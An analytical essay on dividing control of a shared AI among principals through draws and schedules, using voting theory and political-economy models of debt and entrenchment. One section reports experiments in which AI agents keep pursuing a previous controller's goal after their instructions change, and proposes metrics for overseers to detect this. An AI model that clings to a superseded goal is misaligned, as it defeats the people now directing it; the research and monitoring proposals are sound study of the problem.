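Liu and Reis have extended Tijdeman's theorem to parcels of unequal size, which helps if the principals agree on the sizes. The error in a principal's running total is at most the same fraction of the largest parcel, so for three principals it is at most three-quarters of that parcel. With mostly 30-day terms and one indivisible 300-day project, nobody's total would be more than 225 days from its entitlement. This is much weaker than the guarantee for equal terms. If one decision carries half of all the value, the guarantee is nearly useless because it allows an error of 37.5% of the total. A schedule can't balance a parcel that large against the others, so the principals would have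 to divide it, draw for it or compromise on it.

If the principals disagree about what the parcels are worth, the simplest partition gives C a fifth of each one. This guarantees C what the draws would give it on average, but it can waste a lot. For example, if A wants computing power now and C wants launch capacity later, both would do better with more of what they want and less of the other.

A 2025 proposal applies this idea to the whole cosmos. People with ordinary human values, such as friendship and family life, mostly care about what happens near Earth. People with more unusual values, such as creating as much wellbeing as possible, care about the total amount of what they value, and almost all matter and energy is in distant galaxies. Under the proposal, the first group therefore gets the nearby resources and the second gets the distant ones.

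Suppose the nearby resources are worth 100 in total to the first group and the distant ones are worth 1, while the second group has the opposite values. If each group gets half of everything, each scores 50.5. One coin toss for the whole cosmos also gives each an average of 50.5, and so does a separate toss for every galaxy. Giving the nearby resources to the first group and the distant ones to the second raises each group's score to 100. Holding more draws would bring each group's score closer to 50.5 but wouldn't raise the average.

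The numbers depend on the assumption that the two groups want almost entirely different things. The proposal puts the chance of such a future at only about 5%. Critics have also pointed out that some ideals can't coexist. One person may see wild nature as a place of terrible suffering, while another thinks that living in surroundings managed by AI would be torture. Both care about what happens in the other's territory, so a border between them satisfies neither.

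A group that wants no suffering anywhere on Earth has a threshold valuation, so it would rather have a one-in-five chance of controlling the whole planet than a fifth of it for certain.

### What a draw still adds

A schedule keeps totals close to the shares, but one principal has to go first. In Tijdeman's order, A goes first only because ties go to the earlier letter. Going first could matter if the first controller can make choices that are hard to reverse. To decide who does, the principals can number the ten places in the repeating order and draw one as the starting point. C then has exactly a 20% chance of controlling any given term, and still gets exactly 12 of 60 terms.

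A random starting point also protects principals when nobody knows which parcels will turn out to be valuable. If the AI makes a breakthrough in month 23, a fixed order determines in advance who benefits. With a random starting point, each principal's chance of being in control that month equals its share, so its expected value is its share of the total, whatever the months turn out to be worth.

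Random rounding can also make small disagreements about shares less important. Gölz and colleagues give the example of the US House of Representatives after the 2020 census. New York's population entitled it to 26.56 seats, but the formula gave it 26, and 89 more residents would have won it a 27th. If the rounding had been random and had given New York 26.56 seats on average, 89 more residents would have raised that average by only about 0.0001 of a seat. Principals sharing an AI would also have reason to fight over a rounding rule that could turn a tiny change in someone's share into a whole term.

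Independent draws also have the advantage of needing no record of past draws. When a principal joins, leaves or changes its share, Waldspurger's lottery uses the new tickets in the next draw. A schedule or a linked lottery has to track who is ahead and who is behind, so the principals need records that they all trust and a rule for what happens when someone leaves while ahead.

When independent draws are held just before each term, nobody can exploit advance knowledge of who will be in control. Cumulative rounding keeps only part of this protection, because once C has lost the first four terms in a group of five, everyone knows that it will control the fifth.

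## Keeping the AI's work coherent when its controller changes

If nobody knows who will win the next draw, the order can't be exploited, but nobody can plan beyond the current term. With 60 independent draws for 30-day terms, C's stretches of control average about 38 days, and the waits between them average 150 days. If C starts a 90-day job at the beginning of a term, it has only a 4% chance of also winning the next two terms.

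How much C loses depends on whether the work can be paused and resumed later. A half-written program will be just as useful in 150 days if someone saved it, but a cell culture will be dead by then, and a series of nightly observations will have a gap.

Controllers can also undo each other's work. Suppose A wants the AI's processors set up for many small jobs, C wants them set up for one enormous job, and B doesn't mind. If A and C each change the settings whenever they find them wrong, the AI will switch setups about 17 times in 60 terms. If each switch takes two days, that wastes more than a month.

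Changes of controller also hurt outsiders. A chip supplier might offer a discount for a three-year contract, but A has only a 50% chance of being in control when any later bill arrives, so the supplier will want a higher price or payment up front. The principals could agree to honour every contract that any controller signs, which would reassure the supplier but let someone with 30 days of control commit the AI's budget for years. A sensible compromise is to require everyone's consent for any contract that outlasts the controller's term.

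### Combinations that no principal chose

Even if every controller finishes its work and keeps its promises, their decisions may not fit together. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show how this happens in voting: when people vote on several questions separately, the winning set of answers can be one that nobody voted for. In one of their examples, three voters each choose a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes for two Democrats and one Republican, but each picks the Republican for a different office. The Democrats win all three offices by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats.

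Suppose principals A, B and C must decide whether the AI should buy a laboratory, a data centre and a rocket launch. The budget covers only two of these, and each principal wants a different pair. The last two columns compare one draw for all three decisions with a separate draw for each.

| Result | Laboratory | Data centre | Launch | One draw for all three | A fresh draw for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
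| A's choice | Yes | Yes | No | 50% | 28% |
| B's choice | Yes | No | Yes | 30% | 12% |
| C's choice | No | Yes | Yes | 20% | 7% |
| Buy everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% | 28% |
| Buy one thing or nothing | – | – | – | 0% | 25% |

With fresh draws, the laboratory has an 80% chance of being bought because both A and B want it. The data centre has a 70% chance and the launch has a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives a 28% chance of buying all three and going over budget. Altogether, there is a 53% chance of a result that no principal wanted. If the principals instead held a simple vote, with one vote each, they would buy all three every time.

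Separate draws can produce a combination of answers that nobody wants with fewer questions than separate votes can. Brams and colleagues show that when people vote on two yes-or-no questions, the winning pair of answers can't be the least popular one. But suppose A wants only to rent an office, B wants only to buy one, and each has a 50% chance of winning any draw. If one draw decides whether to rent and another decides whether to buy, half the time the AI will do both or neither.

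The paradox occurs in real votes. Brams and colleagues looked at about 1.8 million ballots cast on 28 propositions in Los Angeles County in 1990. None matched the winning combination, which isn't surprising with 268 million possible combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are better evidence. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three measures and 25% for none. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that the winning combination and every combination sufficiently close to it can all receive no votes.

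### When decisions can be taken separately

Brams and colleagues point out that a result may still be good even if it was nobody's first choice. That depends on whether the principals' preferences are *separable*, meaning that each principal's preferred answer to one question stays the same whatever happens on the others. In the budget example they aren't separable. A turns down the launch because it would rather spend the money on the other two purchases, and it might want the launch if the laboratory didn't go ahead. If there were enough money for everything, A's answer on each purchase might no longer depend on the others.

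The earlier proof that one draw and many draws are worth the same on average needs a slightly stronger condition, *additive separability*. Under this condition, the value of each answer is also independent of the other answers, so the total is the sum of the separate values. The purchases fail this condition if, for example, a principal gets three points for its exact combination and nothing for any other. In that case, fresh draws cut A's average from 1.5 points to 0.84 and C's from 0.6 to 0.21.

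An AI's decisions will often fail the test, because the principals want laboratories and launches for what they can do with them. C, for example, has little use for a telescope without a launch. A designer can check by asking each principal whether its answer to one question would change if it knew the answers to the others. If so, those questions belong in the same parcel, with one draw for all of them. This leaves fewer draws, so the outcomes become more spread out. Bundling is still easier with draws than with votes. For 28 questions, a vote on whole combinations would need a ballot with 268 million entries, while a controller only has to make 28 choices.

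### Consistent answers from one dictator

The same problem can make an AI contradict itself. Suppose the principals have to settle three questions: whether the river will flood, whether a flood would justify diverting the AI from its other work, and whether to divert it. A answers yes to all three. B expects a flood but doesn't think it would justify diverting the AI, so B wouldn't divert it. C thinks a flood would justify diverting the AI but doesn't expect one, so C wouldn't divert it. Each principal's answers are consistent, so the AI's are too if one draw picks a principal to answer all three questions. With a new draw for each question, there is a 28% chance that the AI will expect a flood, accept that a flood justifies diverting it, and carry on with its other work.

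A group's preferences can also be circular. Brams and colleagues discuss an 1846 proposal in the US House of Representatives to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico, as a condition of funding the peace negotiations. According to a later reconstruction of the members' preferences, majorities preferred funding with the ban to funding without it, funding without the ban to no action, and no action to funding with the ban, even though each bloc of members had a consistent ranking. Letting one randomly chosen member make all three comparisons would therefore have given a consistent ranking, but randomly choosing a new member for each comparison would have given a circular one about 30% of the time.

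A random dictator's decisions are only as consistent as its opinions. If C is a committee that votes on each question separately, its answers can be circular even when C controls everything. And a 30-day term guarantees consistency only for questions the controller settles within those 30 days.

### The best length for a term

Longer terms mean fewer handovers, but also fewer draws, so the actual shares of control end up further from the intended ones. The best term length balances these two effects.

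Let T be the total number of days, L the length of a term and c the switching cost in days. Assume that the draws are independent, that the new controller bears the cost of each handover, and that the principal's valuation u is smooth and concave. C takes over from someone else when it wins a draw and didn't win the one before, which has probability p(1 − p). There are T/L terms, so C loses about p(1 − p)cT/L days to handovers. Dividing by T turns this into a share, and multiplying by the slope u′(p) turns it into a loss of value. The second line is the loss from spread, with n replaced by T/L:

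cost of handovers ≈ u′(p) × p(1 − p) × c/L

cost of spread ≈ ½|u″(p)| × p(1 − p) × L/T

The first cost falls as terms get longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

L = √(2cT × u′(p)/|u″(p)|)

For the square-root valuation, u′(p)/|u″(p)| is 2p, so:

L = 2√(pcT)

If each handover takes one day and the AI runs for 1,800 days, A prefers terms of 60 days, B about 46 and C about 38.

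Small shareholders want shorter terms because the same shortfall takes a larger fraction of their control. If each falls five percentage points short, A loses a tenth of its control and C loses a quarter. The factor p(1 − p) appears in both losses and cancels out, so the preferred term length depends on how sharply the valuation curves near the principal's share. The square-root valuation curves most sharply near zero. D, with its 1% share, would want terms of eight or nine days, although the approximation is poor for D because it would win only about two of them. A principal with a linear valuation loses nothing from spread, so it would always choose a single draw.

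The disagreement is less serious than it looks. The next table shows how much each principal loses in total from handovers and spread, measured in days of its own control.

| Length of a term | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 32 | 28 | 22 |
| 30 days | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 45 days | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 60 days | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 90 days | 16 | 20 | 21 |

With 45-day terms, everyone is within a day of their best result. If the designer isn't sure, a term somewhat too long is usually safer for A than one somewhat too short, but the reverse is true for C. The approximation also makes long terms look slightly better than they are. At 90 days, C's exact loss from spread is 22 days instead of 18, which would raise its total loss from 21 days to 25.

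The principals' preferences depend on who bears the time lost to handovers. If they split it in proportion to their shares, A prefers 67 days, B 44 and C 33. Half of A's turns come right after another of its own, so A takes over less often relative to its share than the others do. Splitting the lost time therefore increases A's loss and reduces C's.

The best term length grows with the square root of c, the time lost at each handover. If a handover takes 25 days, the best length is five times as long as before, or 300 days for A, 232 for B and 190 for C. Even then, C would lose roughly 95 of its 360 days over ten terms of 180 days. If the time is divided into three blocks, there are only two handovers, and C loses at most 25 days, or none if it goes first. So when c is large, the principals should divide the time into blocks instead of choosing a term length, and draw lots for the order if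 early and late days aren't equally valuable. If each project can run on a part of the AI, they could also split the processors permanently, which needs no handovers.

### Whether agents let go of the old goal

Part of the switching cost is the time a new controller needs to find out what the AI has been doing. The cost is higher if the AI keeps working towards the previous controller's goal.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with *agents*, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long jobs in many steps. Each agent managed an imaginary investment fund. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions for the whole session, set the goal of minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. But under the same instructions, the agent was first to maximise profits until the fund met a certain target, and then to sell its high-emission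 stocks and buy cleaner ones. In every run, the agent had to notice for itself when to switch.

Agents drifted further from the goal the longer they had spent on profits. GPT-4o mini was already drifting badly after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted much less, and after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens, or pieces of text) its only fault was sometimes failing to sell a few of the old stocks. Across the agents, failing to sell the wrong stocks was more common than buying them. Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly all its new money into the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase got longer.

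To find the cause, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the session wasn't the main problem. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with gibberish, and the agents drifted more as the number of gibberish replies increased. This suggests that agents tend to imitate whatever they appear to have done earlier in the session, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

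Those agents knew from the start that their goal would change, whereas in a lottery for control the change comes as a surprise. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to this. Agents spent 15 steps maximising profits before the system prompt was changed, without notice, to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched goals, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers mostly did too. The standard version of Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept maximising profits. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely, so if the handover to C failed, C could lose its whole term and not just the first few days.

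Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over a session from GPT-4o mini. In the hardest version, the older model had spent 32 steps cutting emissions and then ten more in which it should have been maximising profits. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the whole fund into line with the correct goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified that goal and invested new money to suit it, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. In a related test, telling the agents explicitly that the budget included stocks they already held made a large difference to GPT-5-mini and little to the rest.

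Old messages can cause problems, just as old behaviour can. When Menon and colleagues put a goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the next message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt, but the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. An instruction that A left in the session could therefore override C's.

These are simulations with two directly opposed goals, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Results also varied a lot between models and settings, including in a second simulation set in an emergency room. So before the first draw, the principals should run a reversal test on the AI they will share.

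Starting a new session for each controller, and storing each principal's notes and files for its next turn, can avoid much of the problem because a new session contains no old behaviour for the AI to copy. Contracts, purchases and running jobs continue outside the session, so the new controller also needs a complete list of these and should say which ones to wind up.

### A query, a task or a project

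A 45-day term can still end before a piece of work is finished, so the designer also has to decide whether a parcel should contain a single query, a complete task or a whole project.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated program is one long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By this test, each maths problem could be a separate parcel with its own draw, but the whole debugging job should be a single parcel.

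METR measures an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes successfully half the time, based on how long a human expert would take. Agents are usually several times faster than the expert, so an eight-hour task may take the AI only an hour or two. Waiting for a task to finish before handing over control therefore causes little delay.

The horizon has been growing so fast that METR's older tests couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR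 had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

AI companies' internal figures are lower than benchmark results. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, the companies' agents can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of the length the benchmarks would suggest. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

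How long the AI can work unattended doesn't determine how long one principal should direct it, so parcels needn't be as short as 16 minutes. C could check on the AI every quarter of an hour and still control it for 45 days. If anything, unreliable agents are a reason for longer control, because someone has to correct them, and a handover loses that person's knowledge of the project.

People still provide most of the continuity in large projects. OpenAI announced in September that its system could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that humans still set the priorities and agents rarely did high-level planning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and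 none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected and that goals can change as the work goes on. Because connected tasks aren't separable, giving each one a new controller risks the same mismatches as giving each purchase a new controller.

The evidence therefore favours different parcel sizes for different kinds of work. For unrelated requests, a parcel can be one query, since there is nothing to hand over. For an agent's work, a parcel should never be smaller than one task. If the tasks build on one another, the whole project should be one parcel, even when an agent could finish each task in an hour.

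Project-sized parcels widen the spread in how much control each principal gets, because projects differ in length. If the 1,800 days consist of ten 90-day projects and thirty 30-day ones, the 40 draws give the same spread as 30 equal terms. For C, that is 7.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for 60 equal terms. Projects can also overrun. The principals could allow a short grace period to finish a task and deduct the extra days from that principal's next turn. The grace period needs a limit because controllers could otherwise extend their turns by leaving tasks unfinished.

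### What an overseer can count

An overseer doesn't have to judge whether the AI's work as a whole makes sense. Most of the damage leaves records that anyone can count:

- **Reversed actions.** The overseer counts how many purchases, settings and changes to code a later controller undoes within, say, 90 days.
- **Abandoned work.** This is the fraction of the AI's working time that went into projects nobody has touched for several terms. It should exclude projects whose owner is only waiting for its next turn.
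- **Broken commitments.** Cancelled contracts and missed deadlines count here, along with any penalties.
- **Recovery time.** The number of days before output returns to its usual level is a direct estimate of c.

The overseer can use two scores from Arike and colleagues to check whether the AI is still working for its previous controller. The first is how far the AI's new spending on the current goal falls short of what an agent starting from nothing would spend. If that agent would put 80% of its budget into C's aims and the shared AI puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. The second is how much of the old controller's holdings the AI has kept beyond what it should. The overseer should keep the two scores separate, because an AI can spend C's new money correctly while leaving A's old projects running.

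For a queue of jobs, Menon and colleagues' emergency-room measure, the fraction of pairs in the wrong order, is easier to apply. Four jobs make six pairs, so if two pairs are in the wrong order by C's priorities, the score is one third. A simpler check is to ask the AI what its goal is. Arike and colleagues found that the answers closely matched the drift scores, although an overseer shouldn't rely on this check alone.

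Handovers don't cause every reversal or abandoned project, since some reversals correct mistakes and a single permanent controller would abandon projects too. The draws provide a way to estimate the damage that handovers do. In 60 independent draws, A follows itself about 15 times and takes over from someone else about 15 times. Chance decides which happens, so the difference between the two groups in reversals, abandoned work and lost output is an estimate of that damage. C follows itself only two or three times, which is too few for a useful estimate. The principals can put the estimate of c from A's terms into the formula and adjust the length of the remaining terms.

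## What a temporary controller can do to its successors

Handovers waste time even when every controller behaves well. A controller that may lose the next draw also has selfish reasons to leave its successors less than it inherited. It can drain the principals' shared budget, make irreversible choices, or use the AI to keep itself in control.

### Spending a common stock

Suppose the AI comes with a common stock of 100 units of a resource, such as money or prepaid computing time, and there are two terms. Whatever the first controller leaves grows by 50% before the second term, when the second controller spends it all. A unit is worth 1 to the principal who spends it and nothing to the others.

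The first controller can spend the 100 units now or leave them to become 150 in the second term, when it will control them only with probability p. It therefore waits only if 1.5p exceeds 1, which requires p to be above two-thirds. Even A, at 50%, would expect only 75 units from waiting, so it spends everything. B and C have even less reason to wait.

| Arrangement | Total spent | A's average | B's average | C's average |
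|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| One decisive draw | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Partition of the stock | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The winner of one decisive draw would invest, and so would each owner under a partition, because nobody can take their stock away. Repeated draws over a common pool leave every principal with a third less than either alternative would, a much larger loss than most of the losses from handover described above.

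The partition has to divide the budget as well as the terms. Suppose the principals take turns in the order A, B, A, C and so on but share one budget. No principal controls two terms in a row, so each controller knows that somebody else will have the budget next and has even less reason to save than under a lottery.

The result is less extreme if the principals dislike spending everything at once. If each values a term's spending by its square root, A spends 73 of the 100 units in the first term, B spends 88 and C spends 94, while a controller sure of keeping control would spend 40. Goodwill toward the others also makes a controller more willing to invest. A would invest if it valued the others' spending more than a third as much as its own, but C would need to value it more than 58% as much.

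When A spends the whole stock, B and C can't propose a change that A would also welcome, because A would lose 25 units on average by leaving the stock alone. Besley and Coate (1998), in *Sources of inefficiency in a representative democracy*, find the same pattern in elected governments. Given how future governments will behave, no other policy today would make every citizen better off, yet governments may still pass up policies that are efficient by the usual economic standards. All three principals could gain here if the next controller promised A the first 100 of the 150 units, but nothing forces the next controller to keep that promise.

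### Debt as a way to bind a successor

A controller who can borrow can push the stock below zero and leave its successors to repay the debt. Economists have studied this temptation in governments that expect to lose elections. Whether such a government borrows more or less depends on what the parties disagree about.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) considers two parties that want different public goods. Chance decides who wins each election, and both parties raise money with a tax that discourages work. No government can dictate its successor's taxes or spending, but every government repays the debts it inherits.

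In this model, borrowing leads to higher taxes and less money for public goods later. The borrower minds the spending cuts only if it wins again, since otherwise they fall on a good it doesn't want. In the two-period version, debt therefore rises as the chance of re-election falls, whichever party is in office. A ruler certain of staying would balance the budget. Alesina and Tabellini extend the result to an endless series of elections, but prove it only when the parties' chances are close to 50–50.

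The result can reverse if both parties want some of each good. A successor who inherits debt may then cut both goods, which hurts the borrower even after losing office, so the borrower may prefer to leave a surplus. A guaranteed minimum for each good makes borrowing attractive again, because the other party already keeps the borrower's favourite good at the minimum when in office, and repaying the debt can't reduce it further. A rule that guarantees C some computing time in every term could have the same side effect, because C could borrow against the common budget knowing that its own minimum was safe.

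Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, look at parties that disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government expects a successor that wants higher public spending. If the conservative is stubborn enough, meaning it cares more about the level of spending than about the harm from taxes that are too low now and too high later, it borrows more than it would if it were staying in power, because the debt leaves its successor less to spend. A big-spending government that expects to lose has an incentive to save, so that its thrifty successor will spend more.

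If A, B and C want the AI to work on different projects, they resemble the parties in the first model, and each has a reason to borrow. If B mainly wants the AI to do less, the second model fits better. B might empty the budget to stop A from expanding the AI, while A might save to tempt B into having the AI do more.

Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested both predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. The municipalities all held elections on the same three-year schedule under the same rules. Four earlier studies, using American or international data, had found no systematic evidence that governments use debt this way.

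Nobody records how likely a government thinks it is to lose, so Pettersson Lidbom used the actual election results as a rough guide, then corrected for their inaccuracy by estimating each government's risk from how often power changed hands in its municipality. He also accounted for inherited debt, local incomes and population make-up. Right-wing governments certain of defeat ran up about 15% more debt than those certain of staying, while left-wing governments certain of defeat cut theirs by about 11%. This fits Persson and Svensson's model and contradicts the prediction that both sides would borrow more.

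A statistical test found no sign that places where power often changes hands differ in other lasting ways that affect debt, and a second study that compared each municipality with itself found the same pattern. Around elections, right-wing governments raised debt by 12% if they went on to lose and 6% if they won. Left-wing governments raised it by 1.5% if they lost and 7.2% if they won. Debt didn't grow significantly faster where power changed hands often, perhaps because the two sides cancelled each other out. So frequent draws needn't lead to ever-growing debt, although principals who disagree about projects can't count on offsetting each other as the Swedish parties did.

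### Permanent choices and entrenchment

A controller can also bind its successors by building things. It has more reason to start a project that will need little help later. A sea wall protects a town whoever is in office, but a school is little use if the next government won't pay teachers. A government that expects to lose might therefore rush to build the wall and abandon the school.

In *Do Re-election Probabilities Influence Public Investment?*, Fiva and Natvik (2013) used 28 years of data to study whether Norwegian local governments invest more when they are more likely to be re-elected. Norway holds national elections halfway through each local term, which show how popular the local parties are. A local government's own record might affect how its residents vote in those elections, so Fiva and Natvik estimated its chances from votes in the rest of the county. Governments with better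 chances invested more. Right-wing ones raised investment overall, and left-wing ones raised it in child care.

Norwegian governments that expected to lose thus behaved more as if they were building schools than sea walls. A temporary controller of an AI may likewise neglect even good projects if they need years of direction, and prefer those that will run unattended. If C wins a term, it may choose a worse telescope that needs no regular adjustment over a better one that does.

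How much worse can the permanent option be? Suppose a setup that successors can change is worth 1 to a principal in each term it controls and nothing in the others. A permanent setup is worth only k, but in every term, whoever is in control. With n terms left, including the current one, the changeable setup is worth 1 + (n − 1)p on average and the permanent one is worth kn. The controller prefers the permanent setup if:

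k > (1 + (n − 1)p)/n

At the start of 60 terms, the threshold is 51% for A, 31% for B and 21% for C. C would therefore lock in a setup even if it worked only 22% as well as one C could change. The principals with the smallest shares have the strongest reason to make permanent choices, because they are the least likely to get another turn.

If k is 60%, whoever wins the first draw locks in its preferred setup. That draw then decides all sixty terms, and 40% of the value is lost. C's average falls from 12 terms' worth of value to 7.2.

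de Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, describes a similar trade in government agencies. On one common view, officials who know they will leave office restrict what their agencies can decide, which makes the agencies harder for opponents to sabotage but also less effective. An AI's controller could do this by giving its project a separate budget and instructions that nobody can edit.

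The most direct way for a controller to bind its successors is to stay in control. It could train the AI to defer to it, for example, or keep the only copy of the passwords. Manipulating the draw is a separate problem. In the common-stock example, suppose A can spend 20 units to raise its chance of keeping control from 50% to 90%. If A invests the remaining 80 units, they grow to 120, of which A expects 108. This is more than the 100 units A could spend now, so A entrenches itself and then invests.

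The economist Mancur Olson based a well-known argument on the kind of patience A now has, and *Political Compromise* (Acemoglu, 2017) sets out and criticises it. Olson argued that bandits who come and go take everything, so people stop producing, while a bandit who stays has a reason to take less so that people keep working. Acemoglu replies that long-ruling dictators such as Mobutu in Zaire and the Duvaliers in Haiti were among the worst thieves. He also cites his work with Robinson, which finds that rulers are most likely to block economic development when their hold on power is neither very weak nor very strong. A ruler with a very weak hold will soon be gone anyway, so he has no future income to protect by blocking development.

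On this reasoning, giving a controller a bit more security can be worse than giving it none, because a principal with a good but uncertain chance of staying has the motive and the opportunity to hold back anything that would help its rivals.

### Restraint among principals who expect to return

With sixty terms, principals who will meet again can agree to hold back while in control, and can punish anyone who doesn't by refusing to cooperate with them later. Two terms are too few for this kind of punishment.

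Suppose each controller gives every principal its share of the AI's computing power for the term, and each principal values what it gets by its square root. If any controller takes the whole AI for itself, the agreement ends and every later controller does the same. As before, d is the value of the next term relative to the current one. Suppose there is always another term. Sharing gives a principal √p in every term, while grabbing gives it 1 now and p on average in each later term. It shares if:

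√p/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + dp/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + √p)

The common stock gives a different condition. Suppose it grows by a fraction g each term, and a restrained controller spends only the growth. A controller who holds back gives up the stock today in exchange for the growth in each later term it wins, an average of pg per term. With value proportional to spending, it holds back if:

d ≥ 1/(1 + pg)

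The table gives the lowest d at which each principal would cooperate when the stock grows by 50% per term. The columns for "sticky" draws use the earlier arrangement, in which the controller has a 50% chance of staying on before any new draw.

| Principal | Sharing, independent draws | Sharing, sticky draws | Common stock, independent draws | Common stock, sticky draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
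| B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

A principal who is likely to stay in control is less willing to share, because it has less to fear if the others stop sharing, and more willing to save, because it is more likely to enjoy whatever it leaves in the stock. The winner of one decisive draw would never have a selfish reason to share, but it would preserve the stock at any d above 0.67.

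*Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) proves the point about sharing in a much more general model. Several groups produce goods, and whichever is in power divides the output. The groups can't make binding promises, but a group that expects its output to be taken can stop working. If the current ruler is more likely to stay in power, the groups can sustain fewer of the efficient divisions, in which everyone's work and consumption stay the same whoever rules. Frequent changes of power therefore make compromise easier, which contradicts Olson's argument.

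Two assumptions limit how far a designer can rely on the theorem. The model has no capital, so a ruler can't leave its successor with fewer resources, and no ruler can change its own chance of staying in power. A temporary controller of an AI may be able to do both. In a numerical example with two groups, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that both groups would prefer frequent changes of ruler before either knew who would rule first, but the group in power might not want them afterwards. The principals should therefore agree on the frequency of draws before the first one.

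Cunha and Ornelas (2017), in *The Limits of Political Compromise*, add public debt and find that the benefit of turnover can disappear. The parties in their model are identical, except that whichever is in office gets an extra benefit from public spending. If governments can't borrow, restraint is easier when many parties compete, because each expects to spend most of its time out of office, suffering from the others' excesses. If they can borrow freely, restraint is easier with few parties, because each is likely to return to office and will need money left to spend. Cunha and Ornelas conclude that a society should limit turnover or borrowing, but not both.

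A stable compromise needn't follow the shares exactly. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998) study two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power has the final say, and the parties' strength changes over time. In efficient self-enforcing agreements, a party's portion depends on its recent history as well as its current strength. If C's bargaining position varied in the same way, the agreement might sometimes give it more or less than 20%.

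Strong disagreement can support restraint, even though it encourages borrowing. In another of Acemoglu's models, two parties want policies on opposite sides of the one most voters prefer. Voters keep the first party in office as long as it follows their preference, but permanently replace it with the second if it ever chooses its own favourite policy. If the parties' favourites are at distances a and b from the voters', the first party follows the voters when d is at least a²/(a + b)². This threshold is 0.25 when the distances are equal, and rises to 0.56 when the second party is only a third as far from the voters as the first, because the first party has less to fear from a rival whose policy is closer to its own.

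Most principals could meet the thresholds in the table if terms lasted 30 days. C's threshold of 0.91 requires C to value a term about a year away at least 32% as much as the current one. But the table assumes that the stock grows by 50% a month, which is unusual. If it grows by 5% a month, C's threshold rises to 0.990, and C must value a term about a year away at least 89% as much as the current one. A single impatient controller can empty the stock, so continued restraint will often depend on the principal with the smallest share.

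A known end date is a more serious problem. The controller of the 60th term has no reason to leave anything. The controller of the 59th knows this, so the two-term calculation applies and they spend everything too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to the first. The principals could give the arrangement a one-in-60 chance of ending after each term, which keeps the average length at 60 terms. But d then can't exceed 0.983, however patient they are, because the next term may never come. That is enough for C if the stock grows by 50% per term, but not if it grows by 5%.

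The other principals also need to be able to see what a controller has done and to withhold something in response. Neither is certain with an AI. A controller could hide a commitment among thousands of routine transactions, and the AI will keep working for the controller even if the other principals refuse to help.

### What the remedies cost

Separate accounts solve the common-stock problem without relying on anyone's patience. In the two-term example, the principals could set aside 50 units for each term. The first winner keeps its 50 in its own account and can spend them in the second term even if another principal then controls the AI, so it lets them grow to 75. Nobody can spend the other 50 until they have also grown to 75. C's average rises from 20 back to 30, with two draws still held. The account must belong to the principal, because if unspent money returns to the pool, each controller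 will empty its account before its term ends.

Paying for one data centre out of sixty small accounts is hard, so the principals will have to pool money for large purchases and decide who owns what they buy. Some stocks, such as the AI's reputation with suppliers, can't be divided. If C damages that reputation, A and B will also pay higher prices.

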